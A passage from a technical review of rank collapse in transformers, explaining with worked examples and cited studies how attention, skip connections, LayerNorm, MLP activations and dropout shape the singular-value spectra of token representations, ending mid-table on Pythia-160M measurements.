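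A singular value of 12.4 is far from zero on the scale that Wu and colleagues plotted. Even if every pair of tokens had a cosine of 0.99, an angle of about 8 degrees, the small singular values would still be 2.8. They shrink only with the square root of 1 − ρ, where ρ is the cosine, so tokens can lie in a very narrow cone without the smallest singular value being close to zero.

Real tokens are less regular than this. A single pair of near-duplicate tokens pushes the smallest singular value towards zero, so the measured values also imply that such pairs can't be typical of the pretrained models' later layers.

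Wu and colleagues point out that their theory allows the same combination. They construct an arrangement of tokens that attention followed by LayerNorm leaves unchanged from layer to layer, for a particular choice of weights with an adjustable number w > 1. With three tokens and w = 10, it is

(0, 0, 1), (0, −0.1, −0.995), (0.01, 0.0995, 0.995).

All three lie almost along the last axis, though the second points the opposite way. Each token has a non-zero coordinate where all the earlier ones have zero, so none is a combination of the others and the rank is 3. For N tokens, Wu and colleagues prove that the stable rank is at most N/(N − (N−1)/w²). With 128 tokens and w = 10, this bound is 1.01, so about 99% of the squared size lies along one direction.

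Wu and colleagues describe their measurements on trained models as aligned with this construction. That is true of the rank and the narrow region, but not of the smallest singular value. In the three-token example, only the last token has a nonzero first coordinate, and it is 0.01, so the smallest singular value is at most 0.01. Each further token divides this limit by w. With 128 tokens it is 10⁻¹²⁷, which any ordinary rank calculation would count as zero. The smallest singular values of the trained models are far larger, so the construction proves that full rank and strong concentration can coexist but doesn't explain the measured spectra.

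### How far the results extend

Three excerpts are enough to show that a dominant singular value occurs in these untrained networks, but too few to put a frequency on "usually". The paper sets no threshold for dominance and doesn't state how many random initialisations it used. The number of initialisations matters as much as the number of excerpts, because different random weights give different spectra for the same text.

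The token counts are also uncertain. Wu and colleagues cut the excerpts to 128 tokens using BERT's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT have their own tokenizers, which may split the same passage into more or fewer tokens. That would change the maximum rank and the size of every singular value. T5 also has separate encoder and decoder stacks, and Wu and colleagues don't specify which they measured.

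All four models date from 2018 to 2020 and are small by current standards, with pretrained versions ranging from about 12 million parameters for ALBERT to about 220 million for T5. The comparison doesn't show whether much larger decoders have the same spectra, and measurements of those decoders don't all agree on how large the leading component is.

Wu and colleagues released no code, saying that readers can easily replicate the experiments from the instructions. This is largely true for the spectra, since all the experiments ran on ordinary processors and the pretrained models are public. Recomputing the twelve panels for both initialised and pretrained networks, with leading shares before and after centring, would take little work and supply the direct comparison that the published figure lacks.

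## Why does attention concentrate an untrained network's spectrum in one direction?

An untrained GPT-2 or T5 has no segment vector, so the dominant singular value in its later layers must come from the layers themselves. Attention is the best-studied cause. Its outputs are weighted averages, and averages of the same vectors tend to lie closer together than the vectors themselves.

### Averaging two tokens

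The two-token decoder described earlier has attention weights [1, 0] and [½, ½] at every layer. Suppose the value matrix leaves vectors unchanged and the tokens start at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first token attends only to itself, so it stays where it is. The second moves halfway towards the first at each layer, reaching (1 − 2⁻ᵗ, 2⁻ᵗ) after t layers.

| Layers | Second token | σ₁ | σ₂ | Leading share |
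|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.14 | 0.44 | 87% |
| 2 | (0.75, 0.25) | 1.26 | 0.20 | 98% |
| 5 | (0.969, 0.031) | 1.39 | 0.022 | 99.97% |
| 10 | (0.9990, 0.0010) | 1.41 | 0.0007 | 99.99998% |

The rank is 2 in every row of the table because 2⁻ᵗ never reaches zero. The leading pattern u₁ approaches (0.71, 0.71), so both tokens share the dominant direction, and centring would remove nearly all of it.

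The same thing happens in longer texts. Because each row of an attention matrix sums to one, multiplying the matrix by (1, 1, …, 1) gives (1, 1, …, 1) back. Whatever all the tokens have in common therefore passes through unchanged, while the differences between them shrink. If each of N tokens in a decoder attends equally to itself and everything before it, the eigenvalues of the attention matrix are 1, ½, ⅓, …, 1/N, and even the difference that shrinks most slowly eventually halves at each layer. In an encoder, equal weights give every token the same average, so all differences vanish in a single layer.

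In an untrained network, attention weights are nearly equal across tokens. BERT's initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.02 and its token vectors have length 27.7, so each coordinate of a query or key has a standard deviation of about 0.55. An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, each with 64 coordinates, divided by 8, which gives it a standard deviation of about 0.31. With 128 tokens, a typical attention weight is therefore between 0.7 and 1.4 times the equal share of 1/128.

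A real layer also multiplies the average by value and output matrices. Random matrices stretch the shared part and the differences by roughly the same factor, so in a shallow network the balance between them depends mostly on the averaging.

### Pure attention and the cubic rate

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, introduced the idea of rank collapse in transformers. They analysed a network of attention layers without skip connections or MLPs, and split X into a matrix with identical rows, 1xᵀ, and a residual R that holds the differences. For one head per layer, they proved that after L layers

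size of R ≤ (4β/√d_qk)^((3ᴸ−1)/2) × (initial size of R)^(3ᴸ),

where β bounds the weights and d_qk is the number of coordinates in a query or key. They call this rate doubly exponential because the exponent, 3ᴸ, itself grows exponentially with depth. If 4β/√d_qk is 1 and R starts at size 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 10⁻⁸ after three. Halving at each layer would only reach 0.06.

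The cube arises because attention becomes more uniform as tokens become more alike. Substituting 1xᵀ + R for X in the attention scores produces four terms. Two of them add the same constant to every score in a row, which doesn't change the softmax output, and a third adds the same set of scores to every row. Only the fourth, which contains R twice, makes one token's weights differ from another's. Attention then uses these weights to average the token vectors. The shared part 1xᵀ averages to the same vector for every token, so the differences between outputs come from averaging R, which adds the third factor.

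The bound shrinks with depth only if the initial residual is smaller than the square root of √d_qk/(4β), but Dong and colleagues observed collapse with much larger residuals. Adding heads doesn't prevent collapse. A network with L layers and H heads per layer is a sum over Hᴸ paths, each using one head per layer. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, but each path's residual shrinks doubly exponentially.

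Dong and colleagues tested this on BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, before and after training, using 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies. Without skip connections, the relative residual fell rapidly towards zero in all three models. Adding the MLPs back made little difference, but they caution that a trained MLP receives very unfamiliar inputs once the skip connections are removed.

### Causal and local masks

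The proof by Dong and colleagues requires every token to attend to every other token, which rules out decoders. The two-token decoder shows that the cubic rate does not carry over, since its differences only halve. Wu and colleagues proved a more general result, their Theorem 1, which covers causal masks and sparse ones, where each token attends to only a few others. For attention without LayerNorm, skip connections or MLPs,

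μ(X⁽ᵗ⁾) ≤ C (1 − εʳ)^(t/r),

where μ is their measure of the differences between tokens, t is the number of layers and C is a constant. ε is a lower bound on the attention weights that the mask permits. The theorem requires a central token that every other token can attend to, directly or through intermediate tokens, and r is the number of steps that the most distant token needs to reach it. It also assumes that the query and key weights are bounded and that the product of the value matrices doesn't grow without limit.

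In a decoder, the central token is the first one, and all the others can attend to it directly, so r = 1. In the two-token example, ε is ½ and the formula gives exactly the halving in the table. The bound is far looser in other cases. For an encoder with 128 tokens and equal attention weights, ε is 1/128 and the bound falls by 0.8% per layer, although the differences actually vanish in the first layer.

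Local attention slows collapse because each layer passes information only between nearby tokens. If each of 128 tokens attends only to itself and its two neighbours, r is 64. After twelve layers, a token's vector is an average over at most twelve positions on either side, and with equal weights most of it comes from the nearest six. Neighbouring tokens become similar quickly, but the two ends of the text have not yet affected each other. The difference that takes longest to disappear, a gradual drift from one end to the other, shrinks by only about 0.02% per layer. If tokens can attend only to themselves and the token just before them, r is 127, and after twelve layers token 100 doesn't depend on anything before token 88.

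Wu and colleagues compared these two local masks with full and causal attention in attention-only versions of BERT, using their 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts. μ fell exponentially under all four masks, but more slowly under the local ones. Dividing the attention scores by a smaller number, which makes attention sharper, also slowed the initial collapse, especially when tokens could attend to the whole text. But μ is an absolute size, so it can also fall because all the vectors get shorter, which would leave the leading share unchanged.

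### Gradients, and growth despite skip connections

Collapse matters for training because it removes the signal that teaches a network where to attend. If all token vectors are identical, every weighted average of them is the same, so changing the weights changes nothing. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, proved that the gradients of the query and key matrices are then exactly zero, assuming equal attention weights. More generally, they showed that the expected squared gradient of an attention layer's output with respect to the query matrix is proportional to

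‖X‖² × ‖XᵀX − N x̄x̄ᵀ‖²,

where x̄ is the average token vector. The second factor depends only on the singular values of the centred X. The corresponding quantity for the value matrix depends on the length of x̄ and doesn't vanish.

A leading share of 100% is not enough to make the query and key gradients vanish, because the theorem requires identical rows. For example, the tokens (10, 0) and (1, 0) lie along one direction but differ in length, so the centred matrix is not zero.

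Skip connections prevent complete collapse at any finite depth, but the shared direction still grows, according to formulas derived by Noci and colleagues. The formulas are for a network with equal attention weights, a standard scale for the random weights, no LayerNorm and a linear MLP. In this network, attention adds the same random vector to every token, with an expected squared length equal to that of x̄. This doubles the squared size of the shared part of X and leaves the differences between tokens unchanged. The linear MLP then enlarges both by the same factor, so their ratio doubles at each layer. For 128 perpendicular tokens of equal length, the ratio of shared part to differences starts at 1 to 127. It is about 1 to 1 after seven layers, and after twelve the shared part holds 97% of the squared size.

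BERT's starting weights are smaller, so its attention output has only about 9% of the squared length of the average token, and the ratio grows by about 9% per layer instead of doubling. The leading share starts at the 34% supplied by the segment vector and reaches about 60% after twelve layers, which gives a σ₁ of about 240. This rough estimate ignores the MLPs, but it is not far above 200, the highest label on BERT's panels.

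Noci and colleagues also trained transformers of different depths to translate German into English. The deeper the network, the larger the cosines between tokens at initialisation and the harder it was for training to reduce them. In untrained networks, query and key gradients shrank with depth while value gradients grew. Multiplying each block's output by a factor proportional to 1/√L, where L is the number of layers, kept the cosines roughly stable.

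### Longer texts and the spectral gap

Attention also concentrates the spectrum as the text gets longer. *Mind the Gap* (Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner, 2024; presented at ICML 2025) calls this "rank collapse in width", where width is the number of tokens, N. It considers a randomly initialised head whose input tokens are perpendicular unit vectors, and proves that as N grows, the largest singular value of the attention matrix tends to 1 while the second shrinks like 2σ/√N. Here σ is the standard deviation of the exponentiated scores divided by their mean, which measures how uneven the attention is. With σ = 1, the second singular value is about 0.18 for 128 tokens and 0.02 for 10,000.

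The gap appears because a random attention matrix is the sum of two parts. One has every entry equal to 1/N and only one nonzero singular value, which is 1. The other contains the random deviations from 1/N, which mostly cancel, so none of its singular values is large.

Nait Saada and colleagues use this gap to prove that the stable rank tends to 1 as the text grows. But their theorem concerns XXᵀ, whose singular values are the squares of those of X. The small singular values still matter for X itself. Each shrinks like 1/√N, but there are about N of them, so their squares add up to roughly σ² times the square of the leading one. The stable rank of X after one layer therefore tends to 1 + σ², and the leading share to 1/(1 + σ²).

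With σ = 1, the leading share is about 50% and any two tokens are about 60 degrees apart, as in the example used earlier to compare measures. A longer text does not make these tokens more alike after one layer, but a second layer with equally uneven weights raises the cosine between pairs of tokens in a 128-token text from 0.5 to about 0.992, and this cosine approaches 1 as N grows. The small singular values also imply that the stable rank of XXᵀ after one layer approaches 1 no faster than 1/N, not at the N⁻³ rate given in the paper.

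The proof assumes perpendicular inputs, but the gap seems to appear without them too. Nait Saada and colleagues fed sentences from their abstract to untrained encoders from the BERT family and found that the stable rank was lower for longer texts and in deeper layers. The gap also appeared in RoBERTa, with both real and random word embeddings. It appeared in TinyBERT even when the text had more tokens than the model's 312 coordinates, so the inputs couldn't all be perpendicular.

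They fix this by subtracting 1/N from every attention weight, which makes the stable rank of XXᵀ grow in proportion to the length of the text instead of tending to 1. They point out that if the attention weights start out almost equal, the subtraction leaves almost nothing to pass on. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, avoid this by adding each token's own vector back. They use a fixed random mixing matrix with its average subtracted, and prove that the similarities between tokens then behave stably as width and depth grow together.

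### Why decoders keep more directions

Li and Yao (2026) object in *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* that Nait Saada and colleagues treat attention scores as independent random numbers. Real scores are dot products of a limited number of queries and keys, and training adds further structure. Li and Yao's theory is aimed at trained networks, but its simplest case, where all scores are zero, closely resembles an untrained network.

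When attention is uniform, an encoder's attention matrix has rank one, while a decoder's has full rank because each token averages a different stretch of text. The squared singular values of the decoder's matrix add up to 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/N, which is 5.4 for 128 tokens and grows with the logarithm of N. Since the largest singular value is between 1 and 2, the stable rank for 128 tokens is between 1.4 and 5.4. If the inputs are perpendicular unit vectors, X has the same singular values as the attention matrix after one layer. A causal mask therefore leaves several substantial directions, while full attention leaves one.

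Li and Yao prove a similar contrast for some non-zero scores. They assume that k singular values of the score matrix are very large and the rest are bounded. As the text length N grows, the stable rank of the attention matrix tends to k + 1 in an encoder and grows like log N in a decoder.

These results depend heavily on replacing the score matrix with a diagonal matrix of its singular values. The paper itself gives a counterexample in which two score matrices have the same singular values, but one produces rank-one attention and the other produces attention with two large singular values. In trained GPT-2, with 1,024 tokens, the median stable rank of the attention matrices was 1.18, whereas the diagonal model gave 27.5. The zero-score calculation doesn't depend on this replacement, so it is a safer guide to untrained decoders. But it describes only a single head, and the spectrum of X also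 depends on how the heads combine.

### Shared directions that don't need attention

Repeated tokens make the spectrum uneven even at the embedding layer. Davis and Drusvyatskiy prove that when each token has a random embedding and nothing else is added, the stable rank of X is at most about 1/p_max, where p_max is the frequency of the most common token. In their training run of NanoGPT, a small GPT-style model, about one in every 26 tokens was the most common one, so the leading share of such embeddings would be at least about 4%. This leading direction can come mainly from copies of one token, in which case centring would not remove most of it.

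Random weight matrices can also concentrate the spectrum. When Nait Saada and colleagues replaced the attention matrix with the identity, which kept tokens from exchanging information, the stable rank still fell with depth. Each random value matrix stretches some directions slightly more than others, and multiplying many of them compounds the differences. Orthogonal value matrices, which stretch all directions equally, slowed the fall.

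The MLP's activation function is a stronger source in the first few layers. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero, so its outputs have a positive average. For an input drawn from a standard normal distribution, the average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and the average squared output is ½. Two tokens with unrelated inputs then have hidden vectors with a cosine of

(1/2π) / (1/2) = 1/π ≈ 0.32.

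This matches Davis and Drusvyatskiy's theorem that, with random weights, the stable rank of a ReLU layer's output is at most about π for any input. GELU, the smoother function used in BERT and GPT-2, has a weaker effect of the same kind, with a cosine of about 0.19 for standard normal inputs.

These cosines describe the MLP's wide hidden layer, and the skip connection makes them smaller in the running vector. With standard random weights, the output of a ReLU MLP has about half the squared length of its input. Adding this output to perpendicular tokens gives each pair a cosine of about 0.11, so one MLP raises the leading share of 128 such tokens to about 11%. One layer of equal attention with a skip connection would raise the shared part only from 0.8% to 1.6%. The MLP therefore creates most of the shared direction at first, and attention then amplifies it.

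Davis and Drusvyatskiy also bound the stable rank throughout a whole untrained decoder with ReLU. For the normalised vectors at layer ℓ, it is at most a constant times (1 + ℓ)², regardless of the network's width or the length of the text. The result is mainly useful for long texts, because their explicit constant for the output of a single block is more than 160, and the stable rank of a 128-token matrix can't exceed 128.

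Many recent decoders use a gated activation such as SwiGLU, which multiplies each hidden value by a second random projection of the same input. The second projection is negative as often as it is positive, so the average output is close to zero and the shared direction largely disappears. In an experiment with random inputs and weights, Davis and Drusvyatskiy found that the stable rank of SwiGLU outputs grew in proportion to the layer's width, whereas for ReLU it stayed bounded.

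## What keeps the smaller singular values of an untrained network above zero?

Attention makes tokens more alike at every layer, yet Wu and colleagues describe X as full rank after twelve layers in their initialised models. The main reason is the skip connection, which carries each token's own vector past the averaging. How far the smaller singular values stay above zero depends on how strong that path is relative to what each block adds. Researchers disagree about LayerNorm's role, and the result of the main experiment suggesting that it prevents collapse by itself may have another explanation.

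### How the average cosine changes through a layer

In *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, Giorlandino and Goldt (2025) calculate how the average cosine similarity between tokens, ρ, changes with depth in an untrained encoder. Their skip connection multiplies the incoming vector by a strength α before adding the attention output, so α = 1 is the standard transformer.

The theory applies to very long texts. If the query and key weights are small, attention is then close to a plain average, and every token receives the same vector from it. For tokens of length 1, this common vector has an expected squared length of σ_v²ρ, where σ_v² is the average factor by which the value matrix changes squared lengths. The new cosine is

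ρ′ = (α² + σ_v²)ρ / (α² + σ_v²ρ).

Equivalently, each attention step multiplies the ratio ρ/(1−ρ), which compares the shared part of the tokens with their differences, by 1 + σ_v²/α². If σ_v² = 0.2, the ratio grows by 20% per layer when α = 1 and by 5% when α = 2. Without a skip connection, α is 0 and the cosine ρ reaches 1 in a single step.

The ratio stays finite at any finite depth, so ρ never reaches 1. When all pairs of unit-length tokens have the same cosine ρ, the smaller singular values all equal √(1−ρ), so they stay above zero. But they shrink exponentially with depth because the ratio grows exponentially.

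Attention alone would leave perpendicular tokens perpendicular in this limit, because the average of infinitely many of them is zero. The MLP first gives the tokens a shared direction because ReLU's average output is positive, and Giorlandino and Goldt include this effect in their layer-by-layer calculation. They treat LayerNorm only as a rescaling, which leaves every cosine unchanged.

### Two ways to fail

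Larger query and key weights make attention more selective. Giorlandino and Goldt write the standard deviation of the attention scores as β√(ln T), where T is the number of tokens, and find a sharp threshold at

β_c = √(2/(1−ρ))

for normalised tokens, or about 1.41 when the tokens start out perpendicular. Below the threshold attention spreads over the whole text. Above it, a few tokens receive most of the weight however long the text is. For 128 tokens, the threshold corresponds to scores with a standard deviation of about 3.1, ten times the figure estimated earlier for an untrained BERT. In practice the change is gradual and starts at around half of β_c, because real texts are finite.

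Selective attention keeps tokens distinct because different tokens copy from different places, which should stop the smaller singular values from shrinking. However, random initial weights determine which tokens receive attention, and this is hard to change through training. Giorlandino and Goldt call this failure entropy collapse, as opposed to rank collapse. A higher skip strength doesn't fix it, although a lower learning rate partly did in their one-layer model.

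They tested both thresholds by training BERT-style encoders to fill in hidden words in TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. With small query and key weights, 60-layer models trained successfully at α = 1.5 and α = 2 but failed at α = 1. Models with β = 1.8 failed at all three values of α. These models had only 12 layers, to rule out rank collapse as the cause.

Running the published formulas for 60 layers with the test's settings shows roughly how the successes differed from the failure. The last two columns of the table assume 128 tokens of length 1.

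| Skip strength α | Average cosine after 60 layers | Leading share | Smaller singular values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9995 | 99.95% | 0.02 | failed to train |
| 1.5 | 0.93 | 93% | 0.26 | trained |
| 2 | 0.73 | 73% | 0.52 | trained |

All three matrices have full rank and a dominant direction. A leading share of 93% did not prevent training, so a dominant singular value in an untrained network is not in itself a warning sign. At α = 1, though, the differences between tokens had shrunk to about 2% of their length. After only 12 layers, the same formulas give a cosine of about 0.2 at α = 1, which is why ordinary BERT trains without a stronger skip path.

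In decoders, the first tokens of a text average over very few others, so they don't converge at the rate the theory gives. In 50-layer untrained decoders with texts of about 200 tokens, Giorlandino and Goldt found that the cosines among the last 50 tokens followed the theory closely, while those among the first 50 did not. The early tokens can therefore keep some singular values of X well above zero after the later tokens have merged.

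### Where the normalisation sits

The encoders in that test are Post-Norm, meaning they normalise after each skip connection, as the original transformer does. Giorlandino and Goldt calculate that rank collapse occurs much later in modern Pre-Norm models, which normalise only the input to each block.

In their formulas, this happens because a Pre-Norm block adds an output of roughly fixed size to a running vector that keeps getting longer, so each block changes the vector by a smaller proportion than the last. Once the tokens are similar, attention therefore increases the ratio of their shared part to their differences roughly in proportion to depth, not exponentially.

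Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, finds a similar contrast for gradients in networks made only of feed-forward blocks. The paper mainly studies the input–output Jacobian, a matrix that describes how each coordinate of the final vector responds to a small change in each coordinate of the input. The Jacobian's effective rank fell towards zero with depth under Post-Norm but levelled off under Pre-Norm. On CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, Post-Norm networks whose effective rank had dropped to 1–2% of the width scored close to chance. This is good evidence that the skip path protects gradients, but the Jacobian's singular values are not those of X, and a network can lose rank in one while keeping it in the other.

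### Can LayerNorm keep tokens apart?

Dong and colleagues argued that LayerNorm plays no role in rank collapse because its rescaling could be absorbed into the value matrix. Wu and colleagues point out that this puts the rescaling on the wrong side of X. LayerNorm scales each token's row of X by its own factor, which is multiplication on the left, whereas a value matrix multiplies on the right, acting on the columns and treating all tokens alike.

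The corrected argument does not guarantee that the tokens stay apart. For example, they still converge in the two-token decoder from the previous section, with a value matrix that leaves vectors unchanged, when both tokens are rescaled to length 1 after every layer. The second token moves to the midpoint between itself and the first, and rescaling preserves its direction, so the angle between them halves at every layer. It falls from 90 degrees to 45, then 22.5, and is less than 3 degrees after five layers.

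Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this in their Theorem 2, for attention followed by LayerNorm, without skip connections or MLPs. Their LayerNorm only rescales, as RMSNorm does, and the value matrices must be orthogonal, which means they rotate or reflect vectors but don't stretch them. If the tokens start out linearly independent and every token can reach every other through the attention mask, directly or in several steps, the tokens converge exponentially to a single point. Decoders don't meet the condition on the mask, but a corollary covers them if no two tokens start with a negative cosine similarity.

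Other value matrices behave differently. Suppose the value matrix maps each vector (a, b) to (a, b + wa), with w = 2, and the attention weights are still (1, 0) and (½, ½). At each layer the first token's vertical coordinate grows by twice its horizontal one, so after rescaling the token turns steadily towards the vertical axis. Assume it has already reached (0, 1), where it stays.

The second token (a, b) then becomes, apart from a factor of ½,

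(a, b + 2a + 1).

The 1 is the pull of the first token, and 2a is the contribution of the value matrix. When a = −½, the two cancel, so the second token keeps its direction but has half its previous length. LayerNorm restores the length, and the same cancellation happens in the next layer. Without LayerNorm, the second token would keep shrinking while the pull from the first stayed at full strength, so the two terms would no longer cancel and the tokens would merge.

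A second token that starts at (−1, 0) moves to (−0.71, −0.71), (−0.53, −0.85) and (−0.50, −0.86) before settling at (−0.50, −0.87). At that point, the singular values of X are 1.37 and 0.37. With w = 2, the second token ends up apart from the first only if it starts within a particular 150-degree arc; otherwise the two merge.

### Full rank with very small singular values

Theorem 3 extends this construction to longer texts. Wu and colleagues show that, with a causal mask and suitable weights, the same network has at least 2ᵏ resting states of rank k, for every k from 1 up to full rank. They also show that the tokens do not collapse to one direction from a set of starting positions with non-zero volume. They do not prove that tokens reach the full-rank states, and in their simulations only a fairly small set of starting points led there.

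The full-rank states are the concentrated arrangements described earlier, for which the stable rank is at most N/(N − (N−1)/w²). For 128 tokens and w = 2, this bound is about 1.33, so the leading direction holds at least 75% of the squared size. The next three directions hold about 19%, 5% and 1%, and each later one holds about a quarter as much as the one before. Fewer than 20 of the 128 singular values would exceed the usual 32-bit cut-off for rank.

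So Dong and colleagues were wrong to rule out any role for LayerNorm, since it can stop tokens from merging when the value matrices are right. But those matrices must be chosen precisely, and there is no reason to expect random ones to cancel the pull of other tokens. An untrained network is therefore much closer to the case in Theorem 2 than to the one in Theorem 3. In theory, token representations should collapse at initialisation in a network with only attention and LayerNorm.

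### A puzzling result for untrained BERT

Wu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They built five versions of BERT, each in initialised and pretrained form: attention alone, attention with skip connections, with LayerNorm, or with both, and the complete transformer. They ran each with the same four attention masks as before and tracked μ(X), the total size of the differences between tokens.

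μ fell exponentially with attention alone, but adding LayerNorm to an initialised network was enough to keep it steady and well above zero. It also showed no downward trend in an initialised 128-layer model. In pretrained models, LayerNorm was not enough by itself but helped when combined with other components. Skip connections without LayerNorm made μ unstable, especially in deep layers.

Part of the effect comes from the measure μ, which also falls when the vectors shrink. With BERT's starting weights and no skip connections or LayerNorm, the vectors shrink to less than a millionth of their original length in twelve layers. Skip connections without LayerNorm cause the opposite problem, because nothing stops the running vectors from growing.

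However, the length of the token vectors can't explain why the initialised network with LayerNorm stays so stable. In an encoder with BERT's starting weights, the cosine between tokens is, by a rough estimate, above 0.998 after a single layer of attention, and later layers should push it closer to 1. LayerNorm would restore the vectors' length but not the differences between them.

Dropout may keep the tokens apart. During training, it sets randomly chosen coordinates to zero, independently for each token, and BERT's usual rate is 10%. At that rate, two identical vectors given separate dropout masks end up with a cosine of about 0.9, so each layer adds new differences between tokens. The library Wu and colleagues used turns dropout off when it loads a pretrained model but leaves it on in a newly initialised one unless the user switches it off. If dropout was on in the initialised models,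 that would explain why LayerNorm appeared sufficient only in those models.

This is a guess, but it agrees with *Transformers Get Stable* (2024), a study of how signals pass through untrained language models. It reports that all tokens can become nearly identical after only 12 layers at initialisation, but that with dropout their similarity quickly settles at a value below 1. Making the output of each block smaller had the same effect without dropout. Dropout would also have raised the smaller singular values in Wu and colleagues' plots of initialised spectra. Repeating the test with dropout off would settle the question and take little compute.

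### What exact rank can and cannot settle

Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, takes a third position, that a single LayerNorm step leaves the rank of X exactly unchanged. The argument is simple when the learned shift is zero, as it is before training. Rescaling each row by a non-zero factor cannot make independent rows dependent. Subtracting each row's mean lowers the rank only if the vector (1, 1, …, 1) is a linear combination of the rows, which random weights almost never produce.

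Cirrincione concludes that LayerNorm neither contributes to rank collapse nor mitigates it, which goes further than the theorem. Tokens can converge without losing rank, as in the two-token decoder, which kept rank 2 at every layer. Steps that preserve rank can also greatly change the sizes of the singular values. For example, rescaling (10, 0) and (0, 1) to equal length reduces the leading share from 99% to 50%. In the two-token example of Wu and colleagues, no LayerNorm step changes the rank, but the tokens merge without those steps.

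In a second theorem, on skip connections, Cirrincione argues that if X has less than full rank, adding the output of attention to it will almost always raise the rank, because an exact cancellation would be a coincidence. This is a weaker result than it sounds, because matrices with less than full rank are themselves infinitely rare among all matrices. The exceptions also include the most important case, where all tokens are already identical. Attention then gives each token the same output, so they stay identical with or without a skip connection.

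The accompanying experiment on BERT is more persuasive. On text from Wikipedia articles, the average rank stayed at 63.7 out of 64 through all twelve layers with skip connections. When Cirrincione disabled only the skip connections, the rank fell to 1 by layer 6 in every sentence. The LayerNorm and MLPs were still present, so in this network they could not prevent collapse without skip connections. The test measured only how many singular values counted as non-zero, so even with skip connections, all but the largest could still be small.

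### Why the MLP has two matrices

The MLP adds a direction shared by all tokens at every layer, and over enough layers these additions could outweigh everything else. Everett measured this in the part of *Transforming Rank* that concerns representations. The rows of the matrix in that part are separate inputs to a feed-forward network, not tokens of one text, but an MLP also processes each token separately.

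Suppose the MLP's second matrix is missing, so the ReLU output is added directly to the running vector. Each layer then adds a positive amount, on average, to every coordinate. The average outputs of different layers share the direction (1, 1, …, 1), and their sum grows in proportion to depth. Everett measured a cosine of 0.32 between them, matching the theoretical value of 1/π.

The second matrix turns each layer's average output in a different random direction, so these averages partly cancel and their sum grows only with the square root of depth. In untrained Pre-Norm networks with 512 layers and 256 coordinates, the spectra at the last layer were very different.

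| Feed-forward block | Squared size in the leading direction |
|---|---|
| ReLU, one matrix | about 100% |
| ReLU, two matrices | 70% |
| tanh | 8% |

The tanh function gives positive and negative outputs equally often, so it creates no shared direction. With two matrices and ReLU, the remaining 30% was spread over hundreds of directions, and the effective rank, computed with weights of σ, stayed near half the width. So even without attention, a standard untrained block produces one dominant singular value and a long tail of smaller ones.

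These networks still learned despite losing the tail. With normalisation, the one-matrix version had an effective rank of about 2 at initialisation, yet it scored within one percentage point of the two-matrix version on CIFAR-10 at every depth up to 1,000. Everett cautions that the task is easy. These networks also lack attention, so they have no query and key weights that could stop receiving gradient because of collapse.

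### Weakening the skip path during training

Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, tested the skip connection more directly by weakening it during training. They trained Pre-Norm decoders with 12 or 24 layers and about 10 million parameters on web text. After 1,500 steps, they gradually reduced the skip strength from 1 to 0.02, so that by step 3,000 each skip connection passed on only 2% of its block's incoming vector.

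They measured the stable rank of the centred X in the last block and counted a network as collapsed when this rank fell below 1.5. The collapse appeared at a skip strength of 0.02 to 0.03. Attention became almost uniform, and the networks predicted the next token about as well as a model that uses only token frequencies. None recovered after another 4,000 steps with the skip path still weak.

Hofmann and Mäder then tried to repair copies of the collapsed networks by adding a term to the training loss that rewarded a higher stable rank. None of the terms they tried worked in any of the eight networks in the main study. One had a substantial gradient, about 9% as large as the main task's, but it faded before reaching the later blocks, where the collapse was completed. The query and key weights, which have to change before attention can become selective again, received a task gradient of less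 than a millionth in every block of nearly all the networks, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy networks. Noci and colleagues had derived this loss of gradient for untrained networks, but here it appeared after training had begun.

When Hofmann and Mäder gradually returned the skip strength to 1, the stable rank recovered in all eight networks and in all ten networks of a replication. Setting it to 1 in one step raised the query and key gradients by a factor of about ten million before any weights had changed. In most networks, the stable rank rose only once training resumed.

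The networks were still healthy when the skip strength had been lowered to 0.1, but when it was gradually raised again, the 12-layer networks in the main study needed between 0.25 and 0.97 to recover, and the 24-layer networks needed the full 1. Waiting also slowed or prevented recovery. Even after the stable rank had recovered, the loss stayed 0.21 to 0.56 nats above that of healthy networks at the same step, which may partly reflect the training time lost.

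The result was different when a high learning rate caused the collapse. Hofmann and Mäder left the skip path intact in eight healthy 24-layer networks and multiplied the learning rate by 16 for 200 steps. The stable rank fell below 1.5 within ten steps, but the query and key weights still received a usable gradient, and all eight networks regained their rank without treatment. With a multiplier of 32, the rank rose throughout the remaining steps, but no network reached the recovery threshold in time.

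## How does the spectrum change with depth in a trained network?

In a typical trained decoder, the leading direction accounts for a small share of the variance at the embedding layer, more than 90% in the middle layers, and much less again near the output. An untrained copy shows no such change. Delisle and Tan compared the two by running the same 88 articles through a trained Pythia-160M and three randomly initialised copies of it.

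### One model, trained and untrained

Pythia-160M has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. The table gives the percentage of variance along the first two principal components of the centred, pooled token vectors. The ratio column is PC1's variance divided by the total variance in all other directions, calculated from these percentages.

| Token vectors after | Trained PC1 | Trained PC2 | Ratio of PC1 to the rest | Untrained PC1 |
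|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5.0 | 4.4 | 0.05 | 4.5–4.9 |
| Layer 0 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 0.11 | 4.4–4.6 |
| Layer 1 | 21.0 | 4.7 | 0.27 | 4.2–4.9 |
| Layer 2 | 59.4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.9–5.0 |
| Layers 3–6 | 92.4–93.3 | 0.7–0.8 | 12–14 | 3.7–4.9 |
| Layer 7 | 90.8 | 0.9 | 9.8 | 4.1–4.4 |
| Layer 8 | 87.3 | 1.2 | 6.9 | 4.1–4.5 |
| Layer 9 | 78.1 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 4.1–4.6 |
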